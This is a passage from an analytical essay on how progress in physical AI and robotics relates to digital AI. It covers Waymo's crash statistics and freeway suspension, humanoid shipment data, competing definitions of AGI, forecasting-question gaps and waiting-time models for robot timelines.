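where *x* is how far the gripper closes after it first touches the glass, *k* is the combined stiffness of the gripper and the glass, and *F* is the force of the squeeze. If *k* is 10 newtons per millimetre, closing by half a millimetre gives 5 newtons, which is about enough to hold a 300-gram glass. If the gripper closes half a millimetre less, it applies no force and the glass falls. If it closes 3 millimetres more, it squeezes with 35 newtons, seven times as hard as intended. Softer fingers reduce *k* and make the same error less harmful, and a force sensor lets the robot correct it.

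A robot crossing a room encounters such forces only between itself and the floor. But robots and vehicles can also fail for reasons other than small errors of position. Freeway driving is difficult because of what other people do, even though a car usually has more than half a metre to spare on each side of its lane.

### What has changed since February

Rivière and Denain thought the main obstacle to wider use was transferring skills to new objects, places and tasks. Companies have since reported progress. The startup Skild AI says its S1 model can learn tasks lasting up to ten minutes from a single video, and Generalist's GEN-1.5 similarly learns from one short demonstration.

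Deployed machines seem to have changed less. In May 2026, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes from the shelves of a pharmaceutical warehouse and put them in a chute. It took about 40 seconds per item, though Galbot says newer installations are twice as fast. The company also had to train the robot on every new product, which it says takes five minutes. As of September, nobody had announced a solution to any of the harder challenges that Benjie Holson set in January, which include hammering a nail and making a bed.

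Running improved much faster. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human has. The fastest robot at the 2025 games took more than 20 seconds.

### Waymo's record

Waymo runs the largest public test of physical AI. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state regulator figures showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo's taxis have no driver to take over, so their crashes measure skill more directly than Tesla's slowly growing time horizon, which depends on how often drivers intervene.

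Waymo counted 0.67 injury crashes per million driverless miles through June 2026, 82% fewer than the estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with an estimated 1,020 for human drivers. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% fewer.

The human figure is an estimate. Waymo adjusted it to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the size of the gap.

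*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the insurer-funded IIHS, reached a similar result. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and excludes incidents that a person would probably not have reported to the police. It found that Waymo’s cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall than human drivers.

The results for single cities agree less. In San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, its largest reduction, while IIHS found only 35% fewer crashes overall. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things over different periods, but no single percentage describes how much better Waymo drives. The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so Waymo could beat it without driving better than a careful person.

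### The freeway suspension

Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, where its cars have had more trouble. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after more than a year of trips for employees and their guests. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" in The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (2025). Waymo had prepared the cars for thousands of synthetic scenarios and rehearsed rare events such as a car flipping over.

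Waymo stopped freeway service in May 2026 and recalled 3,800 vehicles in June, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction zones, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). It resumed freeway service in July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into another closed construction zone. The next day, one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11 and that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo says the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Its service on city streets continued.

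A regulator's decision removed the cars, but the underlying cause was their repeated failure to work out what a closed lane or a row of patrol cars meant for them. Nothing suggests that they steered badly. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) that an automated vehicle can identify everything on the road but often "can't understand context". Understanding context is close to the common sense that language models learn from text and pictures, so progress in digital AI may help driving more here than in steering or braking.

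### Where Waymo's skill comes from

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out. In October 2024, when its cars already carried hundreds of thousands of riders a week, its head of research still described combining self-driving methods with generative AI in one foundation model as "an opportunity" (Waymo, 2024).

Waymo's *Introducing EMMA* (2024) presents an experimental driving model based on Google's Gemini. The model used no lidar or radar and could not process long stretches of video. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) still described Waymo's work with Gemini as research.

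By December 2025, Gemini had a place in the driving system, which Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains roughly as follows:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar readings and identifies the objects around the car. It handles fast reactions.
2. A VLM, which Waymo trained using Gemini and then adapted with its own driving data, interprets unusual scenes. If a vehicle ahead is on fire, the lane beside it may be physically clear, but the VLM can prompt the car to take another route.
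3. A third network, the world decoder, uses both results to predict what other road users will do and to plan the car's path.
4. A separate layer checks the planned path before the car follows it.

Waymo names Gemini only as a source of the second part. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack enough spatial awareness on their own, which agrees with the tests of general-purpose models on robot arms. Detailed maps record each street in advance, so the car's computer can focus on what is new, such as a temporary stop sign. The company post also says that nothing can replace experience from fully driverless miles.

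General models may also help indirectly. Waymo uses versions of the same large model to simulate traffic and to find mistakes in its cars' driving, and it trains smaller models that run in the car to imitate the large ones. Methods from language modelling also influenced Waymo's decision to replace many small, specialised programs with fewer, larger networks. Its executive Srikanth Thirumalai calls this change "riding the AI wave" in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He also says that systems in which one network turns raw sensor data into steering do not meet Waymo's safety standard. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting that such systems will be safe enough.

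The IIHS study is especially useful here because its crash data end in 2024, when Waymo still described its work with Gemini as research. Waymo's cars were already safer than the average driver and, as far as the company's publications show, had no frontier language model on board.

### Humanoids

Humanoids are selling quickly, but few do physical work. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of the year.

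| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, data production and research | over 60% |
| Service and guidance | about 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses, where many are still being tested. NDTV's examples are Boston Dynamics' Atlas at Hyundai and Hexagon Robotics' AEON at a BMW site.

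Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, puts industrial and commercial uses at more than 70% of shipments in the same half-year, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. Counterpoint's figures for service, manufacturing and warehousing add up to only 37%. The firms may classify the same robots differently, since a robot rented out for shows could count as commercial. Counterpoint's narrower categories are more useful for judging skill, because dancing on a stage and packing boxes require very different abilities. Its breakdown also resembles that of IDC (2026), which found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments in 2025.

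Robot prices have fallen faster than robots' skills have improved. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell 72%, from 593,400 yuan (about $83,000) in 2023 to 166,400 yuan (about $23,000) in 2025. Some of that fall may reflect a shift towards smaller models, such as the $13,500 G1, rather than cheaper versions of the same machine. But prices have also fallen over a longer period. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, told the Hindustan Times that a robot like one his laboratory bought for about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. Cheaper hardware makes it easier to experiment and collect data, but it does not make a robot better at gripping a plate. The hardware also has limits, and the G1 needs about 10 minutes to cool down after 5 to 15 minutes of carrying.

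Nobody seems to know what share of humanoids people steer remotely. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told NDTV that most of the humanoids people see are either teleoperated or limited to very specific paths and chores. That is one supplier's impression, and it does not separate the two groups. Teleoperation is not always a sign of failure, since AgiBot, the largest maker, has people steer robots through chores in a mock convenience store to record training data. Shipment figures include such robots, so they do not show how many humanoids work on their own.

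### Several physical abilities

In deployed machines, running, driving in a city, understanding a roadblock and handling a plate have advanced at different rates and for different reasons. Debates about independence often treat these abilities as a single quantity, but progress in one may reveal little about another. The opening of driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020, for example, gave little indication of when a robot could load a dishwasher. Forecasters who use digital progress to predict progress in robots therefore need to specify which physical ability they mean.

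Some physical abilities were also deployed without help from frontier language models. Besides Waymo's early service, Rivière and Denain mention thousands of autonomous mining trucks and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, which completed 72 flights on Mars, where live control from Earth was impossible. These cases show that some physical skills did not require recent digital progress. They do not establish that the two are causally independent, because digital progress can speed up physical progress without being necessary for it.

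The strongest evidence that physical AI depends on general AI comes from the tasks that robots cannot yet do reliably. Every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks in Epoch AI's review starts from a pretrained foundation model. Purpose-built systems were enough for the simpler jobs that robots already do commercially, so judging from those jobs may underestimate how much the next ones will depend on general AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Sunday Robotics also found that fine-tuning a larger pretrained model on a little high-quality data is the best way to make robots cope with new situations.

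Like Generalist, 1X and Skild AI do not build their foundation models on a VLM. 1X starts from a model that generates video, and Skild AI from simulation. Only the VLM-based approach, which Physical Intelligence, Figure and Google DeepMind use, clearly inherits what a model has learned from text. Safety may also limit how much control companies give to such models. John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check shop shelves, told NDTV that VLAs are nowhere near the required safety levels because nobody can fully explain what they do. Waymo gives a similar reason for checking its planned paths with a separate system.

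Some robot companies are counting on progress in digital AI. Figure uses OpenAI's models to help its robots track their progress through a task. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should concentrate on tasks of five to ten minutes, and that he expects general-purpose AI companies to solve planning for longer tasks. Understanding AI doubts that planning can be separated so neatly from physical work, because people often change their plans because of what they learn while working with their hands.

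## Definitions of general intelligence, surveys and forecasting questions

Two forecasters can agree about what robots will be able to do in any given year and still give very different dates for AGI if only one of them counts physical work. For example, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a paper discussed in the essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab*, uses "AGI" to mean human-level robots, including their bodies, that are available in large numbers for less than $25 an hour. Someone could accept the paper's estimate and still expect AI to do all office work by 2030.

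The essay lists ten ways in which AGI can be more or less complete, including cost, reliability and "physicality". On physicality, systems range from one that can only browse the web, send email and join video calls to one that can perform surgery or supervise a playground. The essay recommends forecasting the whole process rather than the single date people usually give.

### Which definitions require a body

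OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades systems by performance and generality. *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with an educated adult on ten mental abilities. Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to do anything a remote worker can.

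| Definition | Key wording | Could a system without a body qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "most economically valuable work" | Depends on how one counts work |
| *Levels of AGI* | "wide range of non-physical tasks" | Yes |
| Hendrycks and co-authors | "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" | Yes |
| Remote worker | anything a remote worker can do | Yes, but it might have to operate machines remotely |

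OpenAI's definition depends on the word "most", but its charter does not specify a country or a way of counting. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that outperformed people at all of those jobs, and at nothing else, would fall short of "most" by either count. But other jobs also include digital tasks, such as a nurse's record-keeping. If these tasks make up 8% of the remaining work by wages, an AI that also outperformed people at them would reach 46 + 0.08 × 54 = 50.3% and qualify without a body. People in poorer countries can do far fewer jobs from home, so robots would matter much more in a worldwide count.

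*Levels of AGI* treats physical ability as something that makes a system more general but is not required for AGI. Its levels run from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) to "superhuman". The paper already classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI in 2023, so a date for AGI on this scale means little unless the forecaster names the level.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a newer Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also leave out predictions about general robotics, though they acknowledge that AI's means of interacting with the world will matter greatly. They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, rounding down from 11.25, the product of growth from better hardware (1.5), more investment (2.5) and more efficient algorithms (3). None of these factors covers motors, hands or robot data. A forecaster who extends this trend to a date for AGI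 is therefore forecasting a system without a body, even if they don't say so.

Hendrycks and his co-authors leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and limbs. But leaving out motor skill also excludes a form of intelligence, because in people the brain controls the hands, and a robot's control can fail even when its limbs are good enough.

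The remote-worker definition is unclear about whether it includes jobs such as operating a crane from an office. If it does, an AI still needs no body of its own, but the definition covers slightly more physical work with each new teleoperated job.

### The dispute over the "AGI era"

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 set off an argument about whether AGI had arrived. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report of the briefing in which Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term no longer had the contractual force it once had in OpenAI's agreement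 with Microsoft. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI did not formally claim AGI in its launch materials.

Three days later Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, posted that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had helped develop the Hendrycks definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* recounts.

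Other critics raised objections about cognition and measurement. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales doubts that Astra has matched all human cognitive abilities, and expects people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objects that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and what societies choose to reward. She also thinks AGI has no definition stable enough to test the claim against.

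Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 62.7% under the standard rules, which discard that reasoning between moves. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, saw meaningful progress. According to the article, the foundation did not claim that Astra was AGI because the test's closed puzzles leave out the real world's open-ended complexity.

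The critics could have objected more simply that no AI could do the whole job of a cleaner or a plumber. Astra had made real progress at controlling robot arms, but it was still far from doing either job. If AGI includes physical work, that objection is sufficient without any discussion of puzzles. The debate stayed on cognition, which suggests that most of the people involved did not expect AGI to have a body.

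Even under the charter's definition, nobody had to decide whether physical work counts. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 59.3% on a test of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating workflows with several steps. These scores do not show how well people would do, but they are only weak support for the idea that Astra outperforms people at most digital work, let alone most work. Whether physical work counts will matter more once a model clearly outperforms people at nearly all digital work. Under OpenAI's wording, whether AGI has arrived could then depend on the gap between 46% of wages and half.

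### Two forecasting questions and the gap between them

Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, runs separate questions on "weakly general" AI and "general" AI. Only the second includes a robotics test. The criteria for the first come from an early version of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
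|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passing for human in the kind of test that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Passing for human in a two-hour test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on a test of ambiguous sentences; a 75th-percentile score on the SAT mathematics exam | An average of 90%, and at least 75% in every subject, on a broad exam |
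| Games or code | Exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solving 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt |
| Physical work | None | Assembling a model car from instructions |

A single system has to meet all of a question's criteria. It also has to be unified enough to explain, for example, how it solved an exam problem, so a developer cannot simply bundle several specialised programs together.

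According to Futures of Intelligence's *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI* (2026), the median forecasts in February 2026 were February 2028 for weakly general AI and July 2033 for general AI, a gap of five years and five months. Longterm Wiki's copies of the general AI question show the median moving seven months earlier in under three weeks, from April 2033 on 26 February to September 2032 on 15 March. All these forecasts predate GPT-6 Astra and its robot results.

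It is tempting to read the gap as the number of years by which forecasters expect robots to lag behind digital AI. However, the general question is also harder in ways that have nothing to do with robots. Its date is

*T*_general = max(*T*_car, *T*_other),

where *T*_car is the date a suitable system can assemble the car and *T*_other is the date it meets the remaining criteria. If the two-hour conversation turns out to be the last obstacle, the gap does not measure a delay in robotics at all.

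There is also a statistical problem, because the difference between two medians is not the median difference. Suppose a forecaster considers three scenarios equally likely:

| Scenario | Weakly general AI | General AI | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2026 | 2036 | 10 years |
| B | 2028 | 2029 | 1 year |
| C | 2032 | 2033 | 1 year |
| Median | 2028 | 2033 | 1 year |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median lag is one year. The average lag, four years, equals the difference between the average dates. However, Metaculus reports medians, partly because a few forecasts for the distant future can change an average a lot. The two questions also attract somewhat different forecasters.

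The date for weakly general AI may also depend on more than digital skill. An earlier snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a median of May 2027 and puts a quarter of the probability before the end of 2025. The median later moved back by nine months, although language models were improving fast and had long been good enough for the SAT. Forecasters may have doubted that anyone would arrange the required conversation test. If they did, the gap between the two questions understates how far they expected robots to lag.

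Assembling a model car is also a narrow test of physical ability. One successful demonstration is enough, so a robot could pass even if it usually failed. It also would not have to handle wet plates or soft clothes. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, can also resolve on a confident and credible statement from the system's developers, without an independent demonstration. Brockman's remarks did not meet this standard because he did not say that Astra satisfied the criteria, but they show that a company may announce AGI long before its critics agree.

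The gap shows at most that Metaculus forecasters expected general AI, which has to pass a robotics test, to arrive some years later than weakly general AI.

### Why researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI produced a much larger gap. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median forecast, based on 1,714 responses, gave this a 50% chance by 2047. On a separate question about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, 774 researchers put the 50% date at 2116.

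Both survey questions cover bricklaying, surgery and cleaning as much as accounting, but their dates are easily mistaken for a digital date and a physical one. Futures of Intelligence makes this mistake in its abstract, which describes the earlier date as one for "all cognitive tasks", although the site's table of definitions correctly includes physical work.

Researchers also put the full automation of labour 69 years after high-level machine intelligence, although it should come no later. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The gap must come from how researchers understood the questions, so it does not measure how far they expect robotics to lag. The word "occupation" may have made them think of particular jobs, such as surgeon, and of everything a person in that job handles in a day.

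Both dates are now mainly of historical interest. The date for high-level machine intelligence was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, which gave 2060.

An earlier survey, from 2016, is more useful because it asked about specific digital and physical milestones. The median researcher expected robots to fold laundry as well as a clothing shop employee in less than ten years, but thought AI would take more than 30 years to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Ten years later, AI was proving famous theorems, while robots folded towels commercially but still had trouble with jeans. The researchers had the order wrong, even though Moravec had described his paradox almost 30 years before the survey.

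Some newer forecasts separate digital from physical work. Futures of Intelligence predicts that AI will reach human level in knowledge work between 2028 and 2033 and in physical robotics between 2033 and 2045. These estimates come from one author and rest partly on Moravec's paradox, so they are not independent evidence that robotics will lag. The text also describes a two-decade lag, which is inconsistent with ranges that begin only five years apart. A survey could measure the expected lag better by asking each person when they expect AI to do all remote work and how much longer they expect robots to need for a list of physical jobs.

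### How dated predictions about robots have fared

Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and has graded them every year since. Most give the earliest year in which something could happen (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). In mid-2026 he used *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* to settle several of them early.

| Prediction | No earlier than | Brooks's assessment in 2026 |
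|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis that pick up and drop off anywhere in part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo had something similar eight years early, but with remote human help |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Correct; Waymo served five in 2025 |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | No plausible demonstration yet |
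| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | None yet |
| A robot that gives elderly people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | Correct; not even one task works reliably |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | 2030 | Very slow progress, except with suction grippers |

This record is good, but it is easier to be right about the earliest possible date than the actual one. A prediction of "no earlier than 2100" would have held up just as well. The scorecard shows that Brooks was rarely too pessimistic, but it doesn't show that he knew when these machines would arrive. He thinks he was a little too optimistic overall.

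Driverless taxis are the main exception, but Brooks is reluctant to count them as a failed prediction because remote staff help Waymo's cars out of difficult situations, whereas in 2018 companies were promising cars that needed no help. He cites a power cut that darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. The cars made so many requests for human confirmation that the replies came late and some cars blocked junctions. However, Brooks later decided to accept services with remote help for his prediction about 50 cities. By that looser standard, his 2032 prediction was eight years too slow, unless "anywhere" is read strictly. Brooks complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him at his door.

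Company executives have a worse record in the other direction. Brooks collected 20 predictions they made about self-driving cars around 2017. The deadlines for 18 of these had passed by the end of 2025, and he counts none of the 18 as fulfilled.

One chief executive predicts that humanoids will be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Worldwide shipments nearly quadrupled in the year to the first half of 2026. If they reach 50,000 in 2026 and quadruple every year after that, companies will have shipped about 17 million by the end of 2030, and three quarters of those would have to go to American homes for the prediction to come true. Most humanoids now go to entertainment, data collection and research. Brooks has good reason to call such adoption rates implausible.

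His own new prediction is that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though it may improve markedly. This is harder to check because he sets no threshold between pathetic and adequate. In 2018 he also hoped that dexterous hands would be generally available by 2040, so if he is right on both counts, they will arrive between 2036 and 2040.

The scorecard also provides a small test of whether progress in digital and physical AI can be forecast independently. Brooks made his 2018 predictions before large language models existed in anything like their present form. He expected a new "next big thing" in AI from 2023 onwards but admits he had no idea what it would be. Digital AI then advanced faster than most people expected. Futures of Intelligence cites research which found that both experts and skilled forecasters underestimated progress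 on AI tests between 2022 and mid-2025. If someone in 2018 had foreseen all this and moved Brooks's robot dates several years earlier, the forecasts for package delivery and care of the elderly would have been less accurate as of mid-2026. The taxi forecast would have been more accurate, but Waymo achieved most of that progress without frontier language models.

This is some evidence that news about digital AI was of little use for predicting robots over those eight years. But it comes from a handful of predictions that Brooks chose and graded himself, and his latest assessment came before general-purpose models began to control robot arms well, in September 2026. The predictions that fall due from 2030 will be a harder test, as that is the earliest Brooks allows for dexterous hands and for an expensive robot that can get around almost any home.

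## How the answer changes a forecast

The expectation that AI will do all remote work by 2030 should affect a forecast for robots only if digital and physical capabilities are linked rather than independent. If they are linked, simple arithmetic shows how much news about digital AI should change the robot forecast.

### Two milestones and one deadline

Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of reaching a digital milestone by 2030, such as AI that can do all remote work, and a 20% chance of reaching a physical one by then, such as a robot that can do most household chores. Both numbers are invented.

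| | Milestones independent | Robots possible only after the digital milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Both by 2030 | 12% | 20% |
| Digital only | 48% | 40% |
| Physical only | 8% | 0% |
| Neither | 32% | 40% |
| Chance of robots, given the digital milestone | 20% | 33% |
| Chance of robots, given no digital milestone | 20% | 0% |

If the milestones are independent, the probability that both arrive is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, and the chance of robots stays at 20% after the digital milestone arrives. If robots can come only after the digital milestone, every future with robots by 2030 also includes that milestone, so the probability that both arrive is 20%. The arrival of the digital milestone then rules out the 40% of futures without it and raises the chance of robots to 20/60 = 33%.

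The overall chance of robots is 20% in both columns. A link between the milestones determines how far the forecast should move when news arrives, but it does not justify raising the forecast in advance. If a forecaster's 20% already accounts for the help robots will get from digital AI, raising it would count that help twice.

No link between the milestones could raise the chance of robots above 33%, because the chance that both arrive cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one. The limit is lower when the news is less surprising. If the forecaster had been 95% sure of the digital milestone, its arrival could raise the chance of robots from 20% to at most 21%.

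However, a fixed deadline hides the effect of timing. A digital milestone reached in 2027 has three years to help robots before 2030, while one reached in late 2029 has almost none.

### How long robots take to follow

Waiting times handle this better. Suppose capable robots have a 5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that they have not arrived after *t* years is 0.95^*t*, which falls to one half at

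*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 = 13.5 years.

Now suppose that digital AGI, meaning AI that can do all remote work, raises the yearly chance fourfold, to 20%. The median wait from that point is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1 years. These inputs are invented too, but the real dispute is over the same factor: how many times higher digital AGI would make the yearly chance.

| Yearly chance after digital AGI | Median wait after digital AGI (years) | Median wait from today if it arrives in 5 years | Median wait from today if it arrives in 10 years |
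|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (multiplier of 1) | 13.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 10% (2) | 6.6 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| 20% (4) | 3.1 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| 40% (8) | 1.4 | 5.9 | 10.4 |

Learning that digital AGI will arrive in five years instead of ten brings the median date for robots forward by about four years if the multiplier is four, but doesn't change it if the multiplier is one.

A large multiplier requires AI to speed up nearly everything in robot development. If the yearly chance is proportional to the pace of development, quadrupling that chance means cutting development time by three quarters. If half of the time goes on wear tests, waiting for parts and building factories, and AI cannot shorten that half, the multiplier cannot exceed two, however fast the programming becomes.

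### The case for robots soon after AGI

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that the wait would be short. He reasons that an AI that can do every remote job must have mastered real-time control, spatial reasoning and learning on the job, so it could also operate machines. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, which shows that fairly simple machines can do skilled work under competent control. Factories could also change the work to suit robots, for example by mounting a tool directly on an arm without fingers.

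Such robots would be cheap compared with the people they replaced. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing the work of someone paid $30 an hour pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks, if it works around the clock at human speed. At a quarter of human speed, which is typical of recent demonstrations, and with half its time lost to charging, cooling and repairs, the robot would need about 48 weeks. That is still an excellent investment, so price is unlikely to be the main obstacle if robots can do the work at all.

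Binder expects an "industrial explosion" next. People now consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have no workers. An automated economy could build its own workers and reinvest much more. Binder estimated how fast it could grow using US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He found that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If people consumed half of the output, it would double every 20 months.

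*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, reaches a similar figure by a rougher method. In 2022, US manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value for every dollar of physical capital, so their capital could reproduce itself in about two years. The paper shortens this to about one year, mainly because automated factories could run day and night and very capable AI could manage them better. The gain from better management is a guess. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

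Growth would start more slowly, because the economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and then two more to double again, while robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

But the yearly doubling is of little use for estimating the multiplier, because it describes how fast robots could grow in number once they can do the work, not how long after digital AGI they will be able to do it. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder. The person who reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a related objection in an introductory note, that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

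Binder has a good reply to the objection that robots will never manage some tasks. He points out that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other tasks could do that one. At one doubling a year, that growth would take a little over four years, and some of the remaining tasks could be automated in that time. The reply works less well if the remaining tasks are scattered across thousands of remote sites, or if they come up only after a robot has broken down.

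### The case for a long wait

Timothy Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, expects a much longer wait. In a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of METR, published by Asterisk, he gave a median of 50 years until AI could keep itself running and growing without any people. He gave it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10–20% chance of never happening.

The waiting-time model does not fit these numbers, because a constant yearly chance with a 50-year median would imply a 24% chance within the first 20 years. Lee is thinking of stages that must happen in order. Companies first need a prototype with the abilities of a human body, and he expects them to take another 10 to 20 years to reach 100 million or more robots that are affordable and easy to repair. Adding 15 years for this second stage to the waits of 13.5 and 3.1 years gives totals of 28.5 and 18.1 years. Digital AGI would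 then shorten the total wait by only about a third, even though it quadrupled the yearly chance of a prototype.

Lee bases this partly on Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that such robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still far from common. He believes they needed no major technical breakthrough to spread. He is not sure what held them back, but suspects repairs, remaining human labour and thin profit margins. Delivering lunch is a low-value job, so Starship is weak evidence about a robot that could replace a well-paid worker.

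Self-driving cars are better evidence, since replacing drivers is worth a great deal. Understanding AI reports that in 2015 the head of Google's self-driving project said he wanted to make sure his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. More than a decade later, Waymo operates in 11 cities. The same article quotes Rodney Brooks, who observed in 2024 that new technology rarely gets from a lab demonstration into a deployed robot in less than ten years.

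However, this history comes from a world without digital AGI. It is good evidence for a low yearly chance before AGI, but not for how much AGI would raise that chance. Estimating that multiplier requires knowing how much of Waymo's delay came from work that a much better AI could have done, such as interpreting unusual scenes, and how much came from permits, maintenance and car production. Lee would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities to run an economy within ten years. He disagrees with Binder mostly about the robots, including how long they last and how fast factories can produce them.

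### Erdil's long timelines

Ege Erdil, formerly of Epoch AI, also has long timelines, but his best-known forecast is about remote work rather than robots. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he put the median date for full automation of remote work about 20 years away, with a 30% chance that it happens within ten. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from work they could do remotely. If the chipmaker NVIDIA's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years, but he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000.

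Erdil also doubted that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone, because AI research needs experiments, which require chips. He gave a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubled. The doubling in speed that METR estimated at Anthropic is well short of tenfold, but it shows that software progress can accelerate without more chips.

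Some of Erdil's other evidence has become weaker. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had never seen a reasoning model produce a mathematical concept of even slight interest to a mathematician. AI has since proved famous conjectures. A proof does not always introduce a new concept, but his timeline for digital capabilities now looks too long.

Erdil (2024) predicted in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that AI would automate software and the reasoning parts of research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. He distinguished jobs that need dexterity from jobs that only need someone to be present. Teachers and pharmacists, for instance, usually work in person but need little complex movement, so their jobs may be easier to automate than plumbing.

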